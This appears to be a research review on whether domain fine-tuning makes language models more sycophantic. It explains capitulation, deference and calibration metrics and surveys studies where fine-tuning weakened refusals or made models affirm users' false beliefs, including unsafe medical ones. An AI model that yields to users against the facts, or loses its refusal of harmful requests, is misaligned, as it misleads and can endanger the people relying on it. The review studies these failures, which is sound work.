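# Does specialist fine-tuning make language models less willing to contradict users?

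## What it means for a model to contradict a user, and how it is measured

Specialist fine-tuning is the further training of a general chat model on data from one field or task, such as medicine, law or finance. Companies and researchers use it because a general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, may lack the facts, vocabulary or answer format that a field expects. A general model also has behaviors that have little to do with any field. To some degree, it contradicts users who are wrong, acknowledges gaps in its knowledge, and expresses more or less confidence as the evidence warrants. Researchers disagree about how the extra training affects these behaviors. Some expect it to overwrite them, some think the training examples themselves teach the model to agree with users, and others expect little harm or even an improvement.

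The failure examined here is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user, or changing an answer to suit the user, at the expense of accuracy. The term covers more than one behaviour, and researchers often measure related behaviours instead.

### One exchange, five behaviours

A user with a heavy cold asks a medical assistant whether it is all right to take two remedies together. Both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), and the assistant says no because the doses add up and an accidental overdose can cause severe liver injury. The user replies, "I don't think that's right," cites a nurse who once said that two products are fine if they treat different symptoms, and asks whether the assistant is sure. The medical case comes from *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), and the pattern of the objection comes from *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026).

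If the assistant now apologises and says the combination is safe, it has capitulated, meaning it has dropped a correct answer because the user objected. It can hold its answer without being cold. It may explain again or ask what exactly the nurse said, as long as the medical content does not change.

A user may instead build the mistake into the opening question, such as "The two remedies treat different symptoms, so how many hours should go between them?" The assistant has no earlier answer to defend, but it has to notice the false premise and correct it without being asked. Adopting the premise counts as deference to a claim. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 200 questions that contain a false premise.

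The user might also ask how many tablets their own liver can stand. Nobody can determine that over chat, so the right reply is abstention, which means saying that one does not know or that a question has no answer. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so it can only be measured over many answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that a model with 80% confidence should be right roughly 80% of the time. Finally, the user may ask for help forging a prescription. Declining such a harmful request is refusal. The assistant may know how to do it, and no facts are in dispute.

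Much of the evidence about fine-tuning concerns refusal, which is only one way a model can resist a user. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that abstention and refusal are distinct inside the model, but that suppressing abstention also weakened refusal, so there is some link between them. This is a reason to measure the other behaviours when a model loses refusals, but the loss alone does not show whether they have changed.

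Even behaviours that both go by the name of sycophancy come apart. Ping and colleagues put false medical claims to five open models, with and without invented sources. When the claim stood in the opening question, several fake sources raised the rate of agreement from 2.0% to 3.1%. When it came as an objection to a correct answer, the same kind of fake evidence lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, varied only the wording of what the user said after the model had answered. Some messages asserted the opposite verdict and others merely disputed the model's. Across ten commercial models, the two kinds of message produced rankings with an average correlation of −0.01, so knowing which model bends to a stated opinion told them nothing about which one bends to a bare challenge. (Their questions were moral vignettes without an agreed right answer,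 so the result concerns movement, not error.)

High confidence also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer when a user objects. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions and then objected without giving a reason. The model dropped 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

### From raw text to specialist model

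A chat model starts as a base model. In pretraining, the developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text. The base model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In preference training, which comes next, people or another model compare answers, and the model is trained to produce answers more like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this with a separate scoring model that learns from the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers without a scoring model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

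Some developers publish the version of a model produced by each training stage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used such versions to put the same questions to the open model OLMo-2-7B as a base model, after SFT, after DPO and in its released form. Researchers still disagree about which stage introduces sycophancy.

Specialist fine-tuning usually starts with a model that has already been through this sequence. Often it is more SFT, on exam questions with worked answers, consultation transcripts or contracts. Another method is continued pretraining, in which the model again learns to predict the next token, this time in raw text from the field such as textbooks or court judgments. Where software can check an answer, developers may use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes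 its own answers and training rewards those that pass the check. None of these methods is aimed at how the model treats a user who objects, so any change in that behaviour is a side effect unless the training data deliberately includes such cases.

The training may adjust every weight in the model, the weights being the numbers that hold what it has learned, or only a few. LoRA, a cheap and common choice, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$, the specialist model uses

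$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the addition contains 131,072 trainable numbers against nearly 16.8 million in $W$, less than 1%. Taking the addition away gives back the general model exactly. While it is in place, though, the model's behaviour can still differ a good deal from what it was.

A specialist model is best compared with the general model it was fine-tuned from. When that model is unavailable, researchers use a similar chat model without the specialist training, but this comparison is weaker because the two may differ in other ways.

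### Rates of giving way

Many tests use multiple-choice questions, because software can then tell a changed answer from a reworded one. The model first answers each question without pressure. Say it gets $R$ of them right. To measure deference, the tester asks those questions again with a wrong option in the prompt ("I think the answer is B"):

$$\text{deference rate} = \frac{\text{initially right questions now answered with the suggested wrong option}}{R}$$

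To measure capitulation, the tester objects after the model has answered:

$$\text{capitulation rate} = \frac{\text{right answers dropped after the objection}}{R}$$

Both rates exclude questions that the model initially answered wrong, because it may agree with a wrong suggestion on those only because it doesn't know the answer. For longer conversations, Hong and colleagues use Turn of Flip, the average turn at which the model first yields to the user. Measuring abstention requires both the share of unanswerable questions that the model says it can't answer and the share of answerable questions that it declines to answer. The usual measure of refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

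Published rates depend heavily on how the objection is worded. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming a particular answer in the objection, instead of only expressing doubt, raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 50 percentage points. They also warn against testing only a model's most likely reply. Such a test can record a rate of zero for a model that gives way in a fifth of its replies, because its most likely reply is to keep its original answer.

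Scoring matters as much. In Ping and colleagues' test, models dropped 7.0% of their correct answers after one objection. In Joy and Farhan's, 5.9% of replies to the opening question agreed with the user's unsafe belief, rising to 75.7% by the fifth turn. Joy and Farhan applied pressure for longer and tested different models, but they also used a different scoring rule. They count a reply as unsafe agreement if it says that antibiotics do not help colds but that it is not unreasonable to think they helped this user. Ping and colleagues accept a softer tone and added caveats as long as the reply keeps the correct position. Comparing a specialist model from one study with a general model from the other is therefore nearly worthless.

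### Calibration error and the Brier score

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. A value of zero is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

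$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer given at 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. ECE and the Brier score can disagree. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21, because its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

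A tester can measure a model's confidence by asking for it in words or numbers, or by reading the probability that the model assigns to its answer token. A task in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses the first method, requesting a one-word answer with a confidence from 0 to 10 and using the Brier score. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) notes from earlier work that the two measures match imperfectly, so fine-tuning could make one less reliable without affecting the other.

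### The same number of abandoned answers, two different rates

In a hypothetical example, a general model and a specialist model fine-tuned from it each answer 1,000 medical questions, and a user then objects to every answer, right or wrong. Each model abandons 120 right answers and corrects a quarter of its wrong ones, since an objection can lead a model to recheck its answer and find a mistake.

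| | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 600 | 800 |
| Right answers dropped | 120 | 120 |
| Capitulation rate | 20% | 15% |
| Dropped answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 12% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 100 | 50 |
| Net change in accuracy | −2 points | −7 points |

By the capitulation rate, the specialist model is firmer. If the tester divides by all questions, as *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) does for its sycophantic capitulation rate, the models tie. By the net effect of the objections the specialist model comes out worse, simply because it had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. Lee gives the general formula. With starting accuracy $a$, capitulation rate $k$ and correction rate $c$ (the share of wrong answers that the model repairs), the change in accuracy is

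$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

so objections help only while $a$ stays below $c/(c+k)$. The correction rate itself depends on how much room the model has to reply. When Lee let Qwen3-4B write up to 1,024 tokens instead of 96, it rose from 12% to 43%, and a small loss from objections turned into a gain of 5.7 points.

The capitulation rate is the most relevant figure in the table for judging whether a model has become less willing to contradict users, but the general model's rate is based on its 600 right answers and the specialist's on a different set of 800. Suppose the specialist model kept all 600 and learned 200 more, and that the 120 answers it dropped under pressure were split evenly between old and new. It then gave up 10% of the old answers, half the general model's rate, and 30% of the new ones. A fair comparison uses only questions that both models get right without pressure, as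 *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) does in its paired comparisons.

They also split each changed answer into two quantities. The model's margin for the truth is

$$S = \log P(\text{true answer}) - \log P(\text{false answer})$$

and the answer flips only when the user's pressure shifts this margin by more than its starting value. If a model gives the true answer 60% and the false one 30%, the margin is about 0.7. At 90% and 3% it is about 3.4. A push of 1.0 overturns the 60% answer and leaves the 90% answer standing, although the user's words carried equal weight in both cases. Specialist training could thus lower the capitulation rate by teaching the model its subject, with no change at all in how much it yields to a user's say-so. Yao and colleagues deal with the same problem by comparing suggestions on questions that a model held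 about equally firmly.

### When random changes look like sycophancy

If a weak model's correct answers are unstable and it guesses again among four options whenever the prompt changes, a quarter of its new answers will match whatever wrong option the user suggests. Its deference rate will be 25%, even though the suggestion had no influence. Guessing can be distinguished from deference because another half of the answers will be the two wrong options that nobody suggested, whereas a deferential model would switch to the suggested one.

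Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, use this to correct the score. They take medical exam questions that a model answers correctly, suggest each wrong option in turn, and compute the raw deference rate $S_r$. They call a change to an unsuggested wrong option erratic. For questions with $n$ options, they estimate the model's tendency to change at random as

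$$C = \frac{n-1}{n-2} \times \frac{\text{erratic changes}}{\text{all changes away from the right answer}}$$

and subtract the part that would hit the suggested option by chance:

$$S_a = \max\left(0,\; S_r - \frac{C}{n-1}\right)$$

The factor in front of $C$ corrects for random changes that happened to match the suggestion and so were not counted as erratic. For Llama-1B-Instruct, the smallest model in the study, the correction removed the entire raw score of 0.17 when the user claimed to be a medical expert. With a plain suggestion, it only lowered the model's score from 0.61 to 0.57, so small models can be deferential as well as erratic.

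The formula as printed is flawed because $S_r$ is a share of all initially right answers, while $C$ is a share of only those that changed. For example, if 3% of a steady model's right answers change to the suggested answer and 2% change to another answer, erratic changes are 40% of all changes. $C$ is then 0.6, and the formula subtracts 0.20 from a raw score of 0.03. It would subtract only 0.01 if erratic changes were also measured as a share of all initially right answers. An adjusted score of zero is therefore somewhat suspect for a model that rarely changes its answers.

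Christophe and colleagues point out another weakness, the assumption that random changes spread evenly over the wrong options, when some wrong options in medical exams are more tempting than others. Their design reduces this problem by suggesting every wrong option in turn. On a four-option question, random moves to a tempting option count as agreement when that option is suggested and as erratic when either of the other two wrong options is, which matches the one-to-two ratio used in the correction. A test that suggested only the most tempting option would lack that protection.

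The adjusted score requires a suggested option, so it doesn't apply when the user only asks "Are you sure?" For that case, Huang and Zhang have the model answer again with the objection deleted and everything else unchanged. They then subtract the rate at which answers change without the objection from the rate at which they change with it. On their arithmetic tasks, this background rate reached 26% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. Specialist fine-tuning may make a model's answers more or less consistent, and a before-and-after study without a similar control could mistake either change for a change in sycophancy.

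## The view that specialist training overwrites earlier behaviour

A general model learns to correct users, admit ignorance and decline harmful requests before anyone trains it on contracts or case notes. Researchers use the term forgetting when later training on other material weakens an ability or behaviour the model already had. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in small neural networks in 1989. If forgetting explains what happens to specialist models, they become more agreeable by accident. This can happen even when the new data contains no examples of agreeing with a mistaken user, as long as it contains few or no examples of correcting one.

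### What the training loss leaves out

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the new dataset, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer supplied for it, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer. An answer with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11. Training lowers this average by raising the probability of the supplied answers.

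Suppose the fine-tuning data contains only radiology reports, and none of the prompts has a false premise. A model that corrects false premises and a model that accepts them can then have the same loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* about models fine-tuned for finance, medicine and law. Training gives these models no direct signal to preserve behaviour that the data does not cover, so that behaviour may change.

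This would be harmless if each behaviour had its own weights, but behaviours share them. A training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the new loss fastest. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the loss on some older behaviour changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\,\eta\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

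A fine-tuning step also improves the older behaviour when its gradient points the same way as the new task's, and damages it when the two point in opposite directions. Damage is more likely because earlier training has already adjusted the weights to suit the older behaviour. Close to such an optimum, a move in almost any direction makes that behaviour worse.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, put a ceiling on the damage from one step. Under standard assumptions about the network, they prove that

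$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{B}} + C_2\,\eta^2\,\mathcal{L}_{B}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the current batch of examples and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The more improbable the model finds the supplied answers, the larger the gradient can be, and a large gradient can move everything that depends on the same weights. The risk is therefore greatest early on, while the material is still unfamiliar. The ceiling may lie far above the actual damage, though, and it gives no hint as to which behaviour will suffer.

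### How far the model has moved

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it depends on which comes first. Suppose the general model corrects a false claim in half its replies and accepts it in the other half, and after fine-tuning it corrects the claim in only 1%. The divergence is then 1.61 with the general model first and 0.64 with the specialist first. If the specialist never corrects the claim, the first value becomes infinite and the second rises only to 0.69.

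The SFT loss is itself a KL divergence plus a constant, as Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) show in *Retaining by Doing*. It measures the distance from the supplied answers to the model. The general model appears nowhere in it and serves only as the starting point. A developer can bring it back by adding a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{0}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

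where $p_0$ is the general model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues use a penalty of this kind. It is heavy when the new model favours words that the general model found nearly impossible, but in this direction the complete loss of an old behaviour can be cheap, as the 0.69 above shows. They also compute it only on text from the specialist field, so any protection for disagreement is indirect. Their full method, which has two other main ingredients, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.8 to 5.0 points on average across three general tests and kept much of the gain in the field. Those tests cover knowledge and reasoning, and none of them has a user who is wrong.

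The best evidence that staying close to the original model on radiology prompts protects behaviour on other prompts comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers first trained a small network to recognise clothing and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so the network could reach full accuracy in many ways, some much closer to its original predictions than others. The KL divergence from those original predictions, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In language models trained on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, the figure was 71%.

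They then worked out which fully correct labels for the digits were closest to the network's original predictions, and used those for supervised training. The network forgot less than with any other method they tried, including reinforcement learning, which had caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the distance and the forgetting changed with it. However, they could do this only in the toy network, and their tests of the language models covered general abilities and truthfulness, not willingness to contradict users.

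A KL penalty may add little when the training method already keeps the model close to the original. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from reinforcement learning and found about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. SFT doesn't keep the model close in this way, so the penalty could still help more there.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

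Forgetting became a safety concern when researchers found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. One pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. Dolly raised the rates from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively.

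Some details fit the forgetting account well. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, which the researchers put down to larger and less stable changes to the weights. But more passes through the data did not reliably increase the damage, and the researchers suspected this was because an overtrained model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. Refusal weakened unevenly, and malware and fraud were among the categories most affected.

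The models may have learned to comply rather than forgotten how to refuse, because Alpaca and Dolly contain thousands of examples in which a user asks for something and the answer provides it. The choice of examples also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes later work in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics weakened safety the most.

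### A drift that does not depend on the lesson

If specialist training makes models forget earlier behaviour, models trained on quite different things should change in similar ways. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this with 24 traits, among them sycophancy, narcissism, cooperation and willingness to help with harmful requests. They strengthened one trait at a time in up to four ways: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, SFT on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Another language model rated the replies for every trait, including those the researchers had not tried to strengthen.

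The other traits also changed, typically by about a quarter as much as the targeted trait. Some of these side effects depended on which trait was targeted. SFT on cooperation, for example, made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests. But much of the change was the same whichever trait was targeted. Hunter and colleagues define a trait's drift as the average side effect on it from training each of the other traits. Drift alone predicted the side effects of SFT with a rank correlation of 0.58, so one could forecast them moderately well without knowing which trait had been targeted. Whichever trait was targeted, Qwen3.5-9B tended to refuse fewer harmful requests, show less care for the user and claim more often to be sentient.

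Across the 24 traits, the drift also correlated at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, and at 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the rating scale. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that the developer's later training stages had added. In the Qwen models, the drift appeared after a single pass through 50 examples, in batches of eight, that adjusted only a small LoRA addition.

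When Hunter and colleagues trained on neutral data that targeted no trait, the changes were broadly in the same direction but smaller. Care for the user fell by 0.34 on their standardised scale, compared with an average of 0.99 when the data taught a trait, and the correlation with the base-model gap fell to 0.43. The source of the training answers may account for part of the drift. In an earlier version of the experiment, a Llama model trained on another model's neutral answers shifted towards that model's traits. This shift was clear for two of the three models that supplied answers. In another early test, 24 copies of a base model, each trained on a different trait, shifted internally in a shared direction. A base model has no chat training to lose, so a shared drift is not always a return to an earlier state.

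This study trained models on traits rather than a professional field, and fifty conversational answers that display narcissism are very different from 40,000 exam questions. The raters scored replies to test questions, which does not measure capitulation. The study also has only one run for each combination of trait, method and model. It supports the idea that fine-tuning has side effects unrelated to its content, but the size of those effects in a medical or legal model is still unknown.

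*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises an older theory of why a model might revert towards its base, the "elasticity" account of Ji and colleagues. According to this theory, pretraining influences behaviour much more strongly than chat training because it uses far more data. The theory also holds that a model reverts when it is disturbed, and that it reverts faster if it has had more chat training.

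Later experiments only partly support this view. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models given further training on harmless material meant to improve their abilities. Throughout a substantial amount of this training, the models stayed roughly as misaligned as they were at the end of chat training and did not revert to their level after pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that learned a behaviour and then had it trained away until their scores returned to the starting point. They still gave the earlier training data a higher probability than the original model did, and the difference was generally larger after longer initial training. So a model can behave like its base model without having returned to the same state, and harmless training doesn't always move a model back towards its base.

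### Smaller steps on unfamiliar material

If large steps on unfamiliar text do the damage, a developer could take smaller steps there. Prashant and colleagues derive such a schedule from their ceiling on forgetting:

$$\eta_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{B_i}}}$$

where $i$ numbers the training steps and $\kappa$ sets the overall scale. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, and the main term of the ceiling stays constant throughout training. In practice they use a running average of the loss and cap the learning rate. They call the method FINCH.

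In one test, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors. Each method below raised its accuracy on questions about those authors from 53.5% to a little over 80%. The researchers also measured accuracy on general tests and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They asked the model for its confidence in its TruthfulQA answers and computed the Brier score, multiplied here by 100. Higher scores mean worse confidence estimates.

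| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on four general tests | Change on TruthfulQA | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| SFT with a penalty on weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | −12.0 | +13.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

Models can evidently learn the same new knowledge while losing very different amounts of their earlier behaviour. All four methods used the same training examples, so the examples alone can't easily explain the difference. LoRA and the penalty on weight changes did little to preserve truthfulness or confidence, so restricting the weights does not by itself preserve behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that larger weight changes did not consistently go with more forgetting.

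Lowering the learning rate throughout is a poor substitute. It cut the average drop on the general tests to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in SFT on other tasks. A learning rate ten times smaller reduced forgetting, but performance on the target task stayed below what the higher rate achieved, even with more passes through the data.

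Calibration was harder to protect than truthfulness. With FINCH, the model lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, but its Brier score worsened by 9.1, which suggests that its stated confidence deteriorated separately from its knowledge. The researchers also trained the same model on chemistry questions, which are closer to real specialist training than a list of invented authors. There, FINCH did slightly worse than standard SFT, raising the Brier score by 2.6 points compared with 1.4. None of these tests had a user pressure the model, so they are evidence about truthfulness and calibration, not sycophancy.

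### A nutrition model that finds food everywhere

The starkest loss in a specialist model is of something close to abstention. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three general models to estimate the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a meal from a description. The training adjusted all of each model's weights over ten passes through 40,000 English descriptions. The researchers then replaced the meal description with requests unrelated to food. One of the specialist models gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!" Qwen3-8B acknowledged the problem in 99.6% of cases before training but only 10.7% afterwards, inventing a nutritional estimate in the rest.

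The average for the three models fell from 98.8% to 22.6%, even though the prompt in both training and testing told the model to identify irrelevant input and enter zeros. The training data consisted of meals, so the models never had to follow that instruction during training. The scoring is crude, since software just looked for phrases such as "contributes about" that mark an invented estimate, but a fall this large is unlikely to come from the scoring alone.

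Tang and colleagues also tested 16 public models that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics or programming. The programming models' average score on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, fell from 86.1% to 62.5%. Half of the questions in their sample have no answer in the accompanying passage, and a model should decline to answer them. The score combines answerable and unanswerable questions, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from models failing to decline and how much came from poorer reading.

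Their remedy leaves the specialist model unchanged. The specialist answers first, then the general model uses the question and that answer to write the final reply. In the nutrition test, this restored acknowledgement of non-food requests to 98.0%, while the average error on English meals rose only from 16.4 to 18.4, compared with 35.3 for the general models alone. When the specialists were given their own answers to reconsider, acknowledgement fell from 22.6% to 17.9%. The improvement therefore comes from the general model's intact weights, and it does not show whether the specialist lost the ability to acknowledge these requests or merely stopped using it.

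The general model can also defer too much to the specialist. The researchers instruct it to keep the specialist's answer unless it finds a definite error. When they paired general models with versions whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed by a method other than SFT, harmful requests succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 17% for the general models alone and 71% for the altered versions alone.

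The nutrition result fits the forgetting account, but it doesn't rule out the rival one. Every input in the forty thousand examples receives an estimate, so training on them leaves the old habit of checking unused and also demonstrates a new habit of always estimating.

### What should happen if forgetting is the cause

If specialist training overwrites earlier behaviour, a model should lose more of that behaviour the further it moves from the general model. The number of training examples can be a poor guide to that distance. Fifty examples were enough for a measurable drift in Hunter and colleagues' study, while extra passes through Alpaca did not reliably weaken refusal further. A before-and-after study that reports only dataset size is therefore a weak test of this view. A much better test would be to save the model at several points during training and measure its KL divergence from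 the general model at each.

If specialist training overwrites earlier behaviour, it should also weaken unrelated behaviours, and do so in different fields. In a legal model and a medical model made from the same general model, refusal, abstention, calibration and resistance to objections should all tend to weaken, even if the training data has nothing to do with any of them. Forgetting is the wrong explanation if capitulation rises while the other behaviours stay the same, or if it rises only when the training examples show an assistant going along with the user.

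On this view, a model that changes less during specialist training should keep more of its earlier behaviour. Testing this requires comparing models that have learned the field equally well, because a model that has barely learned anything would be expected to change little anyway.

The effect on sycophancy depends on what the earlier chat training taught the model. A drift back towards the base model should make the specialist more sycophantic if chat training had taught it to contradict users, and less sycophantic if chat training had made it sycophantic in the first place.

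## The view that the training examples teach agreement

In much specialist data, as in the nutrition examples, the user asks a question, the assistant answers it, and neither is ever mistaken. On the view that the training examples teach agreement, a model trained on such data learns a new habit of agreeing with users, rather than accidentally losing an old habit of correcting them. It would have learned a different habit from different examples in the same field.

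The mathematics of SFT gives some idea of when this lesson is strong. At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible next token $k$ a score $z_k$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the supplied answer continues with token $y$, the loss at that position is $-\log p_y$, and for every other token

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k$$

A training step therefore pushes down each alternative in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Suppose a correction would start with the word "Actually". When the user in the example has made no mistake, the general model might start that way 1% of the time, and training barely pushes the word down. When the user is mistaken and the supplied answer goes along with the mistake, the general model might have started with a correction 30% of the time, and the push against it is thirty times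 as strong. Examples where the general model would have objected or added a warning, and the supplied answer doesn't, thus teach agreement much more strongly than examples where nobody is wrong.

The formula covers only the prompts in the training data, so only experiments can show whether a model that learns to agree on those prompts also agrees more in other conversations. Researchers have looked for the source of this agreement in the tone, form and errors of the training answers.

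### A warmer tone with the same facts

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the tone of the training data. They took real users' conversations with ChatGPT from ShareGPT, a public collection, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language. They instructed it to keep the meaning and the facts. This produced 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations. They then fine-tuned five general models on these replies, using LoRA for all but GPT-4o: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. The models became much warmer during the first two passes through the data and hardly any warmer after that, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

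All five models became less accurate. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on a set of prompts about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the researchers put the average rise at 7.43 points.

The test of deference added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' on these questions, and 12.1 points higher if the message also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. Their error rate was already about seven points higher when the user stated no belief, so only roughly four of the 11 points depend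 on the user's claim and can be counted as sycophancy.

Even when users stated no belief, mentioning that they felt sad widened the gap between the warm and original models from 7.43 to 11.9 points. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model, so the warm models were not simply responding to any friendly remark.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments to test whether warmth was the cause. In one, they checked whether the training had damaged the models more generally. Scores on broad knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Forgetting should weaken several behaviours together, so these results are some evidence against it. The evidence from refusals is limited, because refusal might have weakened if the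 training data had not included examples of it. The researchers had sampled equally from six kinds of conversation, including refusals, so that the models would not unlearn refusing.

The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length lowered the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most important control was a "cold" version of the same data. GPT-4o and two of the open models learned from the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and test, their errors ranged from 3 points more than the original's to 13 points fewer. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful whatever the style, the cold models should have become worse too. (The two GPT-4o versions had different learning rates, so that pair is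 a less exact comparison than the others.)

Finally, the researchers instructed three of the original models to be warm, without training them further. Accuracy fell again, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when the user stated a false belief, although the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after training. Forgetting cannot explain this drop, because these models had no further training. Something about producing warm text must make agreement more likely, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other.

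*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes how much of the damage is due to warmth. Using controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the loss after fine-tuning on ShareGPT to distribution shift, meaning that the new conversations differ from the model's earlier training data. It also found that the effect of warmth varied with the task, model and training method.

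The two results are compatible. A cold rewrite changes the tone too, in the opposite direction. If training on ShareGPT conversations does some harm and a blunt style offsets it, the cold models would look unharmed. Comparing warm and cold models shows that tone matters, but not how a model trained on the original replies would have turned out.

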